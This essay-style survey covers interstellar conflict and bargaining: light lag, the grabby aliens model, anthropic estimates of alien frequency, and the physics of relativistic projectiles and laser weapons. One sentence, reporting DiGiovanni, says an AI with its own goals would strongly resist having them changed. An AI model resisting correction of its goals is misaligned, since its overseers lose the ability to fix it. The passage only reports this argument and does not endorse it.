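# Conflict, bargaining and cooperation between expanding interstellar civilizations

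## What interstellar distance changes about war and agreement

The study of interstellar conflict and cooperation concerns whether civilizations from different stars would fight, trade, ignore each other or divide the available space if they came into contact. Nobody has found a civilization beyond Earth, so the field has no cases of its own. Researchers work instead from physics, which limits how fast anything can travel, and from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers also consider ethics, because some possible outcomes involve far more lives than Earth has ever held.

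### Light lag

Nothing, including news, travels faster than light. Light lag is the resulting delay before one place can learn of events in another or respond to them. A light year is the distance light travels in a year, so the lag in years equals the distance in light years. Sending a question and receiving the answer takes twice as long.

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.2 light years away. A government on Earth that sent a question to a settlement there would wait about eight and a half years for the reply, which still fits within a career. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026, *The Search for Technosignatures*), so an exchange between its opposite edges would take about 200,000 years, roughly two thirds of the time our species has existed. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, and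 Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast puts the round trip for information at about 5 million years. An observer there with a good enough telescope would now see Earth as it was 2.5 million years ago, when human ancestors were making some of the first stone tools.

These delays make agreements harder to enforce. A treaty on Earth depends on inspection and a fairly prompt response when one side cheats. Between opposite edges of the galaxy, one side would not see the other's violation until 100,000 years after it happened, and any punishment would take at least another 100,000 years to arrive, by which time the violators might be long gone. The delays also complicate war, because a commander sees only the enemy's past positions and has to guess where everything will be when the attack lands.

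Light lag can also help a defender, because anything slower than light arrives after the light from its departure. A ship travelling from Proxima Centauri at a tenth of the speed of light would need 42 years to reach the Sun. Telescopes here could detect its departure after 4.2 years, leaving almost 38 years to prepare. The warning time is shorter for faster ships, and an attack with a beam of light would arrive without warning.

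Delay also affects communication within a civilization. Vidal and colleagues note that settlements across a galaxy would have trouble even keeping a common time, and they suggest that broadcast hubs might continually transmit important information to the most distant colonies. It is harder to see how anyone could govern the colonies through such hubs, because every order would respond to reports that were thousands or tens of thousands of years old. A civilization on this scale may be a set of colonies with a common ancestry more than a single state.

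### Who could meet, and with how much power

An expanding civilization, biological or artificial, is one that keeps settling new star systems and using their resources. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues describe a narrower category, "loud" aliens, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. Most of the field's estimates of when civilizations might meet come from their model of where loud aliens arise. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that industry run by AI could spread between stars while leaving only faint traces, so an expanding civilization might not be easily visible.

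The Kardashev scale is the usual measure of how much power a civilization uses. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, while estimating how strong a radio signal an alien civilization could send. His three types use power roughly on the scale of a planet, a star and a galaxy. Later writers replaced his figures with round numbers, each ten billion times the one before.

| Type | Kardashev's description | His figure (watts) | Later round figure (watts) |
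|---|---|---|---|
| I | Close to the level of Earth in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |
| II | Commands all the energy its star radiates | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| III | Commands energy on the scale of its galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 10³⁶ |

The round figures allow values in between. If P is a civilization's power in watts, its rating is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10.

Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses the world's average energy supply in 2025, 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, to calculate K = 0.73 for humanity on the Kardashev scale. A galaxy-spanning (Type III) civilization, one that can use most of a galaxy's energy, would have at least 10²² times as much power as humanity.

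Humanity could not reach the galactic level of energy use in the roughly 5,800 years that Kardashev calculated from growth of 1 percent a year, because even a ship at nearly the speed of light would need tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the galaxy. A civilization at that level, called Type III, would not have to be united. It could consist of millions of settlements, most of which had never exchanged a message and a reply. Astronomers have looked for the dimmed starlight and waste heat that energy use on this scale should produce, and Vidal and colleagues report no promising candidates.

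Branches of humanity that settled different stars could become strangers to one another, and some writers expect more serious conflicts between them than with aliens. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016) names our own species and "our robotic descendants" as the more likely enemy. DiGiovanni warns in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that if settlement begins before people have thought through their values together, the distances between the resulting civilizations could severely reduce their ability to coordinate.

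The other possible parties are AI systems that succeed humans or aliens. They might carry out their makers' wishes or have displaced their makers. Machines tolerate long voyages better than living bodies do, so a first meeting could well involve only machines. DiGiovanni adds that an AI with its own goals would have strong reasons to keep them from changing. If so, an AI might be a more predictable partner over a million years than a society whose values drift, but a more dangerous enemy if its goals were bad.

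### Payoffs, equilibria and expected value

A small invented example can introduce the terms from game theory. Two civilizations live ten light years apart, and an unclaimed star lies halfway between them. Each can send ships to claim the star, or hold back. A payoff is a number that records how good an outcome is for one party, by that party's own standards. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| | B holds back | B claims |
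|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | They share the star: 5 each | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A claims** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | Their ships fight and ruin it: 0 each |

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, that no party can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Sharing is not an equilibrium, because a civilization whose neighbor holds back can claim the star and get 8 instead of 5. Fighting is not one either, because a civilization whose neighbor claims the star can hold back and get 2 instead of 0. In the two equilibria where each side makes a definite choice, one civilization claims the star and the other holds back.

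The hard part is settling which of them it will be. Ships at half the speed of light need ten years to reach the star, and light from their departure takes just as long to reach the other home. If both sides launch at the same moment, each home learns of the other's decision only as the fleets arrive.

So each side has to guess what the other will do, and it can compare its choices by expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each side believes the other has a 60 percent chance of claiming the star. Claiming then has an expected value of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.2, and holding back has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2. The two are equal, so neither side can gain by acting differently if both claim with a probability of 60 percent. This too is an equilibrium. Both sides claim, and the fleets fight, in 36 percent of cases. Both would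 have preferred an even split, worth 5 to each, but a promise to share would help only if each expected the other to keep it.

### Suffering risks

Expected value matters most when an outcome is improbable but enormous. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that has worked most on suffering risks (s-risks), has defined them in two ways. Its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) counts suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to all the suffering one should expect in the future. Its talk *S-risks* (2017) instead uses a fixed threshold of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

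A war that caused more suffering than all of Earth's history would certainly meet the fixed bar, but it might not meet the other definition if the future will contain a great deal of suffering anyway. The fixed bar is easier to apply to a war between stars because it doesn't require a forecast of everything else that will happen. Neither definition requires the future to be bad overall. Althaus and Gloor, for example, class the existence of 10²⁵ unhappy beings as a suffering risk even in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones.

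Conflict is one way such an outcome could happen. The 2017 talk argues that agents who compete for the same resources may do things that cause suffering even when all of them dislike it, and Althaus and Gloor mention threats against a compassionate opponent as a tactic of extortion. Nobody knows how likely any of this is, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, adding that the answer depends heavily on which definition one uses.

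### How the subject arose

The subject began with a question that the physicist Enrico Fermi asked at lunch in Los Alamos in 1950: "But where is everybody?" His companions understood that he meant extraterrestrials. *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985) collects letters from the three other physicists at the table. What he was implying is still disputed. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) argues that he doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. Gray relies on Herbert York's memory that Fermi explained the lack of visitors by the difficulty of the journey, its cost or the short lives of technological civilizations. But York also recalled Fermi calculating that visitors should have come "long ago and many times over", and he told Jones to discount the remarks Gray relies on because he remembered them only hazily.

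The argument now called the Fermi paradox dates from 1975, when the astrophysicist Michael Hart reasoned that a civilization capable of interstellar travel would fill the galaxy within a few million years. Since no aliens are here, he concluded that none exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument to machines that build copies of themselves. A traveller at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in a million years, and Vidal and colleagues calculate that Earth has existed long enough for 4,500 such crossings. They reject Hart's conclusion because people have barely begun to search for traces of visits. Gray objects that the argument rests on several untested assumptions, including the assumption that a fully settled galaxy would stay settled. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, argues that the puzzle, whatever its name, remains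 the central one for the search for alien intelligence.

One possible answer to the puzzle is that civilizations fear each other, and work on this idea drew on Cold War strategy. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) analyzed how two nuclear powers might each be tempted to attack for fear that the other was about to. According to Nautilus, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell later applied similar ideas to settlements in the solar system, arguing that mutually assured destruction could keep the peace between them because a single hole in a dome could kill thousands. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) popularized the dark forest argument, which claims that civilizations should hide and should destroy any other they detect. Moral philosophers came to the subject mostly through longtermism, which DiGiovanni describes as the view that we ought to focus on influencing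 the long-term future, because most of the beings we could affect will live then and because we can predictably do them some good. For longtermists, war in space bears on whether humanity should expand at all, and the philosopher Émile Torres has argued that it should not.

### The questions

Whether any of this matters in practice depends first on when and where expanding civilizations would meet. If they do meet, the weapons that could work between stars or galaxies, and whether attack or defense has the advantage, would affect when striking first is worthwhile. They would also affect whether the possible presence of unseen third parties makes a strike more or less tempting. Humanity already faces a version of this problem in deciding whether to reveal Earth's location. Past first contacts between human societies may offer some guidance on that decision, if the comparison holds.

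Conflicts could also arise among humanity's own descendants, who would at least start with a common history. Why might civilizations fail to reach a bargain that both prefer to war, and what would a workable division of space look like? How could threats and extortion turn a dispute into vast suffering? Does the likelihood of conflict make humanity's expansion worse than leaving the same space to whoever would otherwise have settled it, or to nobody?

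## When and where expanding civilizations would meet

When and where expanding civilizations would meet depends on how fast and how far they could spread and on how common they are. Speed and range depend mostly on physics, and estimates of both are fairly solid. How common expanding civilizations are is much harder to estimate, because humanity is the only civilization anyone has observed and researchers disagree about how to reason from one case.

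### How fast and how cheaply a civilization could spread

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what humanity would need to send a self-copying machine, or replicator, to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does and to automate any task. Their replicator weighs 30 grams and builds its copies from the rock it lands on. An acorn, which does something similar with soil, can weigh as little as one gram. A fixed launcher at home, such as a long magnetic gun, accelerates the probe, so it needs a rocket only to slow down on arrival.

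| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The energy would come from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. Machines would mine Mercury for the material and use power from the first mirrors to mine faster. On these assumptions, they would use up the planet in 31 years. Each galaxy would be sent two probes at the two lower speeds, but 40 at 99 percent of light speed, because a speck of dust can destroy a probe moving that fast.

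Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator. With a 500-ton one, based on a design from 1980, collecting the energy for the fusion launch would take about 11,400 years instead of six hours. That is still far shorter than the flights, many of which last billions of years. The energy needed is therefore unlikely to stop a civilization that has already settled its own star system. However, a replicator might not work after lying inert for such a long flight.

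Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching replicators directly at nearly every destination, whereas most older proposals had settlers hop from star to star. With direct launches, two or three generations of replicators are enough to reach every star. They also calculate that probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could by now have arrived here from about 2.6 million galaxies.

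### How much of the universe is within reach

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the same limit at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that light arriving from there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph are beyond this limit, so nothing that leaves Earth now will ever reach them.

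A ship that keeps up a fixed fraction of light speed covers that fraction of the distance light would, and volume grows with the cube of distance. A civilization expanding at a tenth of light speed could therefore reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed. Delay reduces its reach much less. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years before setting out loses about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years loses about 20 percent. After roughly 150 billion years, no ship or signal could leave our small group of galaxies.

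Some civilizations will therefore never meet. If two set out today from places more than 33 billion light years apart, even their fastest ships could not reach a common point. This limit applies if dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. If dark energy weakened enough, the limit would disappear, and every expanding civilization would eventually meet others on all sides, however rare they were.

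### The grabby aliens model

Hanson and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how common expanding civilizations are. In their model, visible alien civilizations, which they call "grabby", all expand at the same constant speed until they meet each other. Grabby civilizations also prevent civilizations like ours from arising in the space they hold.

The model starts from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 proposal that evolution has to pass through some number, n, of "hard steps" before it produces a technological civilization. A step is hard if its average waiting time, a, is much longer than the time available, T. The chance of completing one such step in time is about T/a, and the chance of completing all of them in order is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization. Cancer researchers use the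 same formula for tumors that need several rare mutations.

Earth's history gives a rough value for n. On planets where every step succeeds, the wait for each step and the time left at the end have the same average length, T/(n + 1), however difficult each step was. Earth's habitable period, T, is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into it, which implies n = 12.5, and about 1.1 billion years remain, which implies n = 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

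The hard-steps model makes humanity look strangely early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times as long, and the power law strongly favors planets that stay habitable longer. The model implies that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Hanson and colleagues propose that a deadline explains our early arrival. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, new civilizations can arise in empty space only before then.

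The model has only three parameters:

- The power n comes from Earth's history, as above.
- The rate at which grabby civilizations arise comes from today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Hanson and colleagues treat it as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. They argue that the date is informative even if our descendants never expand.
- The speed of expansion comes from the fact that astronomers see no grabby civilizations.

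A selection effect weakens the inference from an empty sky to the absence of grabby civilizations. Imagine a civilization that starts a billion light years away and expands at 80 percent of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light gets here after 1 billion years and its settlers after 1.25 billion, so people on Earth could see it for only 250 million years before it arrived. At 10 percent of light speed, they could see it for 9 billion years. Slow grabby civilizations would by now cover patches of sky much larger than the full Moon. Fast ones are hard to observe because, in most cases, one that began early enough for us to see it would also have reached us by now, and we would not exist. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

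With these inputs, they estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which, at the galaxy density they use, would fill a region between about 370 million and 2.5 billion light years across. Our descendants would meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. These dates assume that humanity starts expanding fairly soon, because they are for contact between two frontiers. An early meeting is possible but unlikely. In one of the two scenarios for which the paper gives detailed figures, the earliest 1 percent of contacts come within 19 million years, and in the other they come within 6 million.

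Quiet civilizations could be closer, but they would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than ten thousand to one for us to expect that even one other civilization had ever existed in the Milky Way. If this is right, contact with aliens will almost always take place between galaxies, and a meeting between civilizations from neighboring stars would involve two branches of humanity.

### Objections to the model

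Biologists dispute the hard steps. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites a forceful challenge by Mills and colleagues from 2025 and offers a model that does without them. It is mathematically close to one that the physicist S. Jay Olson published in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), where civilizations appear at random and grow like bubbles in boiling water. Let X be the average number of civilizations that started early enough and close enough to have reached a given galaxy by now. If they arise independently, the chance that none has arrived is e⁻ˣ, and so

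share of the universe taken = 1 − e⁻ˣ.

Half the universe is filled when X = 0.69 and 99.9 percent when X = 6.9, so a tenfold increase in the number of civilizations takes the universe from half full to almost full. In Kipping's model, expansion at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by today if one galaxy in a million had ever produced an expanding civilization. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

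Very rare civilizations could therefore fill the universe whether or not the hard steps are real. The contact dates are less certain. Kipping calculates what a given birth rate would lead to but leaves the rate open, whereas Hanson and colleagues need the hard steps to turn our own date into a forecast. All these models, including Olson's, assume that galaxies are spread evenly through space, which is roughly true only over distances of more than about 250 million light years. The smallest regions in the grabby aliens estimate are not much bigger than that.

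The speed estimate depends on grabby civilizations being visible. The faint machine industry described in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* could spread slowly without our noticing. Hanson and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest that astronomers could then look for the civilizations' borders, which would appear as long, subtle arcs across the sky. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, finds that even visible civilizations could hold a substantial part of the universe while we see none. An empty sky is therefore weak evidence that nobody is expanding, though it is decent evidence against expansion that is both slow and conspicuous.

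Humanity may also not be early. Small, long-lived stars have violent flares, and a planet close enough to be warm may keep one face permanently toward its star. If such planets are barren, most of the civilizations expected to arise after ours will never exist, and there is no early arrival for a deadline to explain. Hanson and colleagues reply that these objections rest on the assumption that life must follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean worlds would avoid most of the problems. Their reply is reasonable, but nobody has yet found life on either kind of planet, so better data might remove the model's central puzzle.

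### How the answer depends on reasoning from our own existence

The estimates differ most over how to treat the fact that we exist. Philosophers call this anthropic reasoning and mainly use two rules for it. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should also give more weight to theories on which more observers like us exist, in proportion to their number.

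Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, uses a simple example to show how strong the SIA is. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. Suppose civilizations arise once per 10¹⁰ stars, once per 10²⁰ or once per 10³⁰. The highest rate would give a trillion civilizations, at least one of which would surely have come here, so we can rule it out. The SIA favors one per 10²⁰ over one per 10³⁰ by a factor of ten billion, because there would be ten billion times as many civilizations like ours. The SIA thus pushes the estimated rate up until it almost conflicts with the fact that we see no other civilizations. Some decision theories lead to the same behavior because a choice that every civilization like ours makes has more effect if there are more of them.

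In Finnveden's full calculation, with ships traveling at 80 percent of light speed, other civilizations will already have taken 95 percent of the reachable universe by the time our descendants arrive. If humanity never expanded, others would eventually reach about 70 percent of the remainder, leaving only 1.5 percent of the reachable universe empty. Whether that is good depends on what they would do with the space. Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, trusted the estimate of how common civilizations are only to within a few orders of magnitude. Finnveden agreed that the exact numbers were unreliable but replied that many of the doubtful assumptions cancel out. He defended a range of 30 to 95 percent for the space that others would occupy in our absence, which seems to refer to the 70 percent figure.

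Kipping gets a lower share from the same rule. The number of observers like us depends on the birth rate of civilizations multiplied by the share of space still empty. This product peaks at X = 1, when expanding civilizations hold 63 percent of the universe.

Cook (2022), in the Center on Long-Term Risk report *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, ran one large simulation under both the SIA and the SSA. Under the SIA, many grabby civilizations will almost certainly appear in the region we can affect. Under the SSA, Cook is about 85 percent confident that none will. The SSA favors worlds in which we are typical, and we are just as typical if long-lived stars are barren as we are if the universe is full of aliens. Someone certain that those stars can support advanced life would conclude, even under the SSA, that others probably exist.

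| Estimate | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | SSA, by Cook's reading | Others hold 40–50% of the universe now |
| Kipping | SIA | Others most likely hold about 63% now |
| Finnveden | SIA | Others take 95% of our reachable universe before we arrive |
| Cook | SIA | Almost certainly many others in the region we can affect |
| Cook | SSA | About 85% likely that there are none |

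Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues make an error in anthropic reasoning. They use the time left on Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, which already treats us as a typical case, and then compare us with all civilizations. Hanson answered on his blog, and Cook stood by the objection in the forum discussion of his own report.

If other expanding civilizations exist, a civilization from Earth could end up with a tiny or a large share of the region that light from here can reach. In the simulated world that best fits our observations, the others hold 22 percent of the universe today, and a civilization from Earth would end up with about 0.1 percent of that region. In another world that Cook describes, where expanding civilizations are nearly fifty times rarer, it would get 31 percent, about half of what it could have taken with no rivals.

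No theory of anthropic reasoning is generally accepted, so the chance that expanding civilizations ever meet is very uncertain. The time scale is less uncertain. In Cook's best-fitting world, the first civilization we could see appears about 1.5 billion years from now, and the chance of its light arriving within the next century is one in twenty million.

### The shape of a border

If each civilization expands at the same speed in every direction, its territory is a sphere until it touches a neighbor. Two civilizations that started together meet on a flat surface halfway between their homes. If A started before B, the border consists of all the points where

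distance from A − distance from B = speed × A's head start.

The surface where two civilizations meet is a hyperboloid that curves around the one that started later. With many neighbors, the territories fit together like the cells of a foam. Early civilizations have large territories, and in simulations by Hanson and colleagues, small latecomers appear in the gaps between them. The model leaves open whether civilizations fight or keep a peaceful border when they meet.

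Suppose civilizations A and B start a billion light years apart and both expand at half the speed of light, with A setting out 400 million years earlier. Ignoring the expansion of space, they meet 1.2 billion years after A set out, 600 million light years from A's home and 400 million from B's. A's home world learns of the contact 600 million years after it happens. If it replies at once, its instructions reach the border 1.2 billion years after the contact. Those at the frontier therefore have to decide alone or follow a policy set at home before anyone knew whom they would meet. Some home worlds would never learn of the contact at all. Ord calculates that a ship that gets more than about 8.2 billion light years from Earth, measured by where galaxies are today, cannot send a message back, however long Earth waits.

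Settlers at the frontier would usually get some warning. In the example, B's advance settlers could first see A's original star system 400 million years before contact. If both sides travelled at 99 percent of light speed, the warning time would be only about 3.5 million years. Ord adds that a patient civilization could avoid giving any warning by postponing all visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer leave the region it was going to settle.

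### Would the two sides be technologically equal?

In the example, A could have a head start of up to two billion years over B, because A's settlers would take that long to reach B's home. By comparison, our species has existed for about 300,000 years. If technology kept improving indefinitely, the older civilization would normally be so far ahead that it could take whatever it wanted, and there would be little point in studying strategy or negotiation between equals.

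Light lag shrinks the gap somewhat, because discoveries made at home take time to reach the frontier. When A and B meet, A's frontier has received 600 million years of research from home and B's has received 400 million, so A's head start of 400 million years has become an effective lead of 200 million. In general, the lead at the border is the head start multiplied by (1 − s/c), where s is the speed of expansion and c is the speed of light. At 99 percent of light speed, the lead would be 4 million years. This assumes that the home world does the most advanced research and shares it. Even a lead of 4 million years would be an overwhelming advantage if there were always more to discover.

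A ceiling on technology would matter far more. If a civilization can discover most of what physics allows within, say, a million years, then both sides will have done so long before they meet, and a head start would give no advantage. Some ceilings certainly exist. Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probe flies at 99 percent of light speed, so no later invention could make it more than about 1 percent faster. They also describe a diamond memory with one bit per atom, a gram of which could hold about twenty times all the data that people had stored when they wrote. The grabby aliens model in effect includes a ceiling on travel, since all its civilizations expand at the same speed. It is less clear that weapons, defenses and strategy have limits that everyone reaches, and the known limits hold only for known physics. Kipping warns that assumptions about advanced behavior tend to age badly,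 citing the canals that astronomers once saw on Mars.

With a ceiling, the two sides would also have fairly equal local resources. A would have the larger territory, but ships from its home would need 1.2 billion years to reach the border at half the speed of light, so nearby resources would matter most early on. Both frontiers reach the border at the same moment and at the same speed, so each side would by then have held a galaxy ten million light years behind the border for 20 million years.

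None of this would help a civilization that was still confined to its home planet when the settlers arrived. It would have perhaps a few centuries of science, while its opponents might have reached the limits of technology hundreds of millions of years earlier.

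## Weapons that could work between stars and between galaxies

Better technology helps in a war only if one side can reach the other with something destructive. Known physics allows four main kinds of weapon: fast projectiles, beams of light, invasion fleets, and small probes that build an army from local material. Physicists have also speculated about vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly light speed, but nobody knows whether anyone could cause it.

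### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile is an object sent at a large fraction of light speed that destroys by its kinetic energy, without any explosive. For a mass m at speed v, that energy is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At low speeds this is almost the same as the familiar ½mv². Near light speed, γ grows without limit, and so does the energy.

Over a distance L, light from the launch arrives after L/c and the projectile after L/v, so the longest possible warning is

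L(1/v − 1/c).

If a weapon is launched at 0.9c from 10 light years away, the light from the launch reaches the target after 10 years and the weapon after 11.1, which leaves 1.1 years of warning. Korhonen (2013) calculated the kinetic energy of a 1,000-kilogram object at several speeds in *MAD with aliens?*, in gigatons (billions of tons) of TNT. The table adds warning times to his figures, and a row for 0.9c from *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026).

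| Speed | Energy of 1,000 kg (gigatons) | Longest warning, 10 light years | Longest warning, Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.107 | 90 years | 22.5 million years |
| 0.25c | 0.709 | 30 years | 7.5 million years |
| 0.5c | 3.33 | 10 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.75c | 11 | 3.3 years | 830,000 years |
| 0.9c | 28 | 1.1 years | 280,000 years |
| 0.99c | 130.8 | 37 days | 25,000 years |

Korhonen puts the world's nuclear arsenal at 6.5 gigatons of TNT, so a one-ton object moving at 0.99c would carry about twenty times as much energy. Blowing Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 10³² joules, the energy of a rock about 5 kilometers wide at the same speed, though wrecking the surface would take far less.

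A launcher has to supply at least as much energy as the projectile delivers. A launcher that wasted half its energy, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume for their probes, would use nearly two years of humanity's present energy supply to launch one ton at 0.99c. A civilization that captured all of the Sun's light would collect that much energy in three microseconds.

The warning times in the table assume that someone sees the launch and recognizes it. Otherwise, the defender has to spot a small object in flight. Korhonen made a rough estimate for a large fusion-powered probe moving at 0.12c. A telescope like Hubble might detect its heat at 10 to 20 astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun), which he says would give 12 to 24 hours of warning. The warning drops to about 10 to 20 hours after subtracting the time the light takes to reach the telescope. At 0.99c, an object first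 visible at 20 AU would arrive less than two minutes after its light.

Faster projectiles should be easier to see, at least inside a galaxy, because the thin gas between the stars heats them. By the formulas in Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), a one-meter cube at 0.99c would reach about 1,360 kelvin, hot enough to glow. Between galaxies the gas is millions of times thinner, and the same cube would stay below 30 kelvin. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, suggest looking instead for the faint background radiation of the universe reflecting off the object. The reflection's apparent temperature would drop quickly while its brightness rose, a pattern that no known natural source produces. The pattern is much weaker at 0.64c, and they had not yet worked out how far away anyone could detect it. Radar is another possibility, but Garner, Lakhtakia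 and colleagues (2017), in *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed*, calculated that the peak echo varies by many orders of magnitude depending on whether an object is approaching or receding, and vanishes for one receding at almost light speed. A radar station would therefore be unable to detect a projectile moving that fast once it had passed.

Small errors in aim grow over a long flight. At 0.99c, a sideways error of one meter per second would put a projectile 320,000 kilometers off course after 10 light years, about 25 times the width of Earth. A projectile with sensors and thrusters could correct its course on the way, and the earlier it did so, the less fuel it would need. To move its point of impact by Earth's radius, it would have to change its sideways velocity by 0.2 meters per second if it acted a year before arrival, but by 1.8 kilometers per second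 if it acted an hour before. Wiblin describes projectiles that, unlike any beam, could survey the enemy galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of their flight and only then choose a target.

### Damage from gas and dust

A projectile also has to survive the trip. Most of the research on this concerns Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send gram-scale probes to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, found that gas would damage a quartz surface to a depth of about 0.1 millimeters. Dust grains, which each blast out a small crater, would erode about half a millimeter. A single grain 15 micrometers in radius could vaporize a one-gram craft, but in their dust model a collision with one is extremely unlikely. Sandberg cites newer evidence that large grains may be more common than such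 models assume.

Estimates of the shielding needed are modest. *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (2023) gives 1.4 to 3 millimeters for the Starshot probe, and *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) recommends about a centimeter of graphite or quartz. These figures come from calculation and simulation, because nobody has fired dust at a target at such speeds.

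Weapons would probably fly faster, and estimates of erosion at higher speeds are less certain. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) notes that no theory describes how grains at close to light speed damage a solid. If erosion keeps growing in proportion to a grain's kinetic energy, as it does in the model by Hoang and colleagues, the trip to Alpha Centauri at 0.99c would remove about 15 centimeters, and a flight of 10 light years about 35. A one-ton graphite rod 20 centimeters thick would be 14 meters long, so it could lose 35 centimeters from its front end and still hit with over 97 percent of its mass. A projectile that steers needs more protection than a plain slug because its guidance system is more delicate. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman (2022), in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft*, explain that the gas ahead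 effectively hits a fast craft as a beam of charged particles, which produces radiation inside the shield.

Crossing to another galaxy may be no more damaging to a projectile than a short trip within one. At the densities given in *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, a ship would meet as much intergalactic gas over the 2.5 million light years to Andromeda as it meets in a quarter of a light year in our part of the Milky Way. This excludes the gas and dust inside the two galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that at 0.99c a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram strikes with the energy of a grenade. They expect only about one in 31 unshielded probes to survive their longest flights, about 13 billion light years. At the same dust density, dust between the Milky Way and Andromeda would destroy fewer than one probe in a thousand.

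### Beams

A laser gives no warning, and its reach depends on diffraction, the spreading of waves after they leave an opening. Light of wavelength λ from a circular mirror of width D forms a spot at distance L with a radius of about

r = 1.22 λL/D.

The mirror must therefore be larger for a more distant target or a smaller spot. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometer and a spot the size of Earth, the formula gives these widths:

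| Distance to target | Width of mirror |
|---|---|
| 4.2 light years (Proxima Centauri) | 7.6 km |
| 10 light years | 18 km |
| 100,000 light years (across the Milky Way) | 180,000 km |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 4.5 million km |

A planet-killing mirror could thus be as small as a town if it were at a nearby star, but in Andromeda it would have to be three times as wide as the Sun. Some writers have misapplied the formula. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* concludes that diffraction makes lasers ineffective between galaxies, but it overestimates the width of the spot by a factor of a thousand and so underestimates the beam's intensity by a factor of a million. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique by Space-Warfare-Analysis, claims that hitting a spot of a few hundred kilometers would require a mirror 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ meters wide. The correct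 figure is about 10¹¹ meters, somewhat less than the distance from Earth to the Sun.

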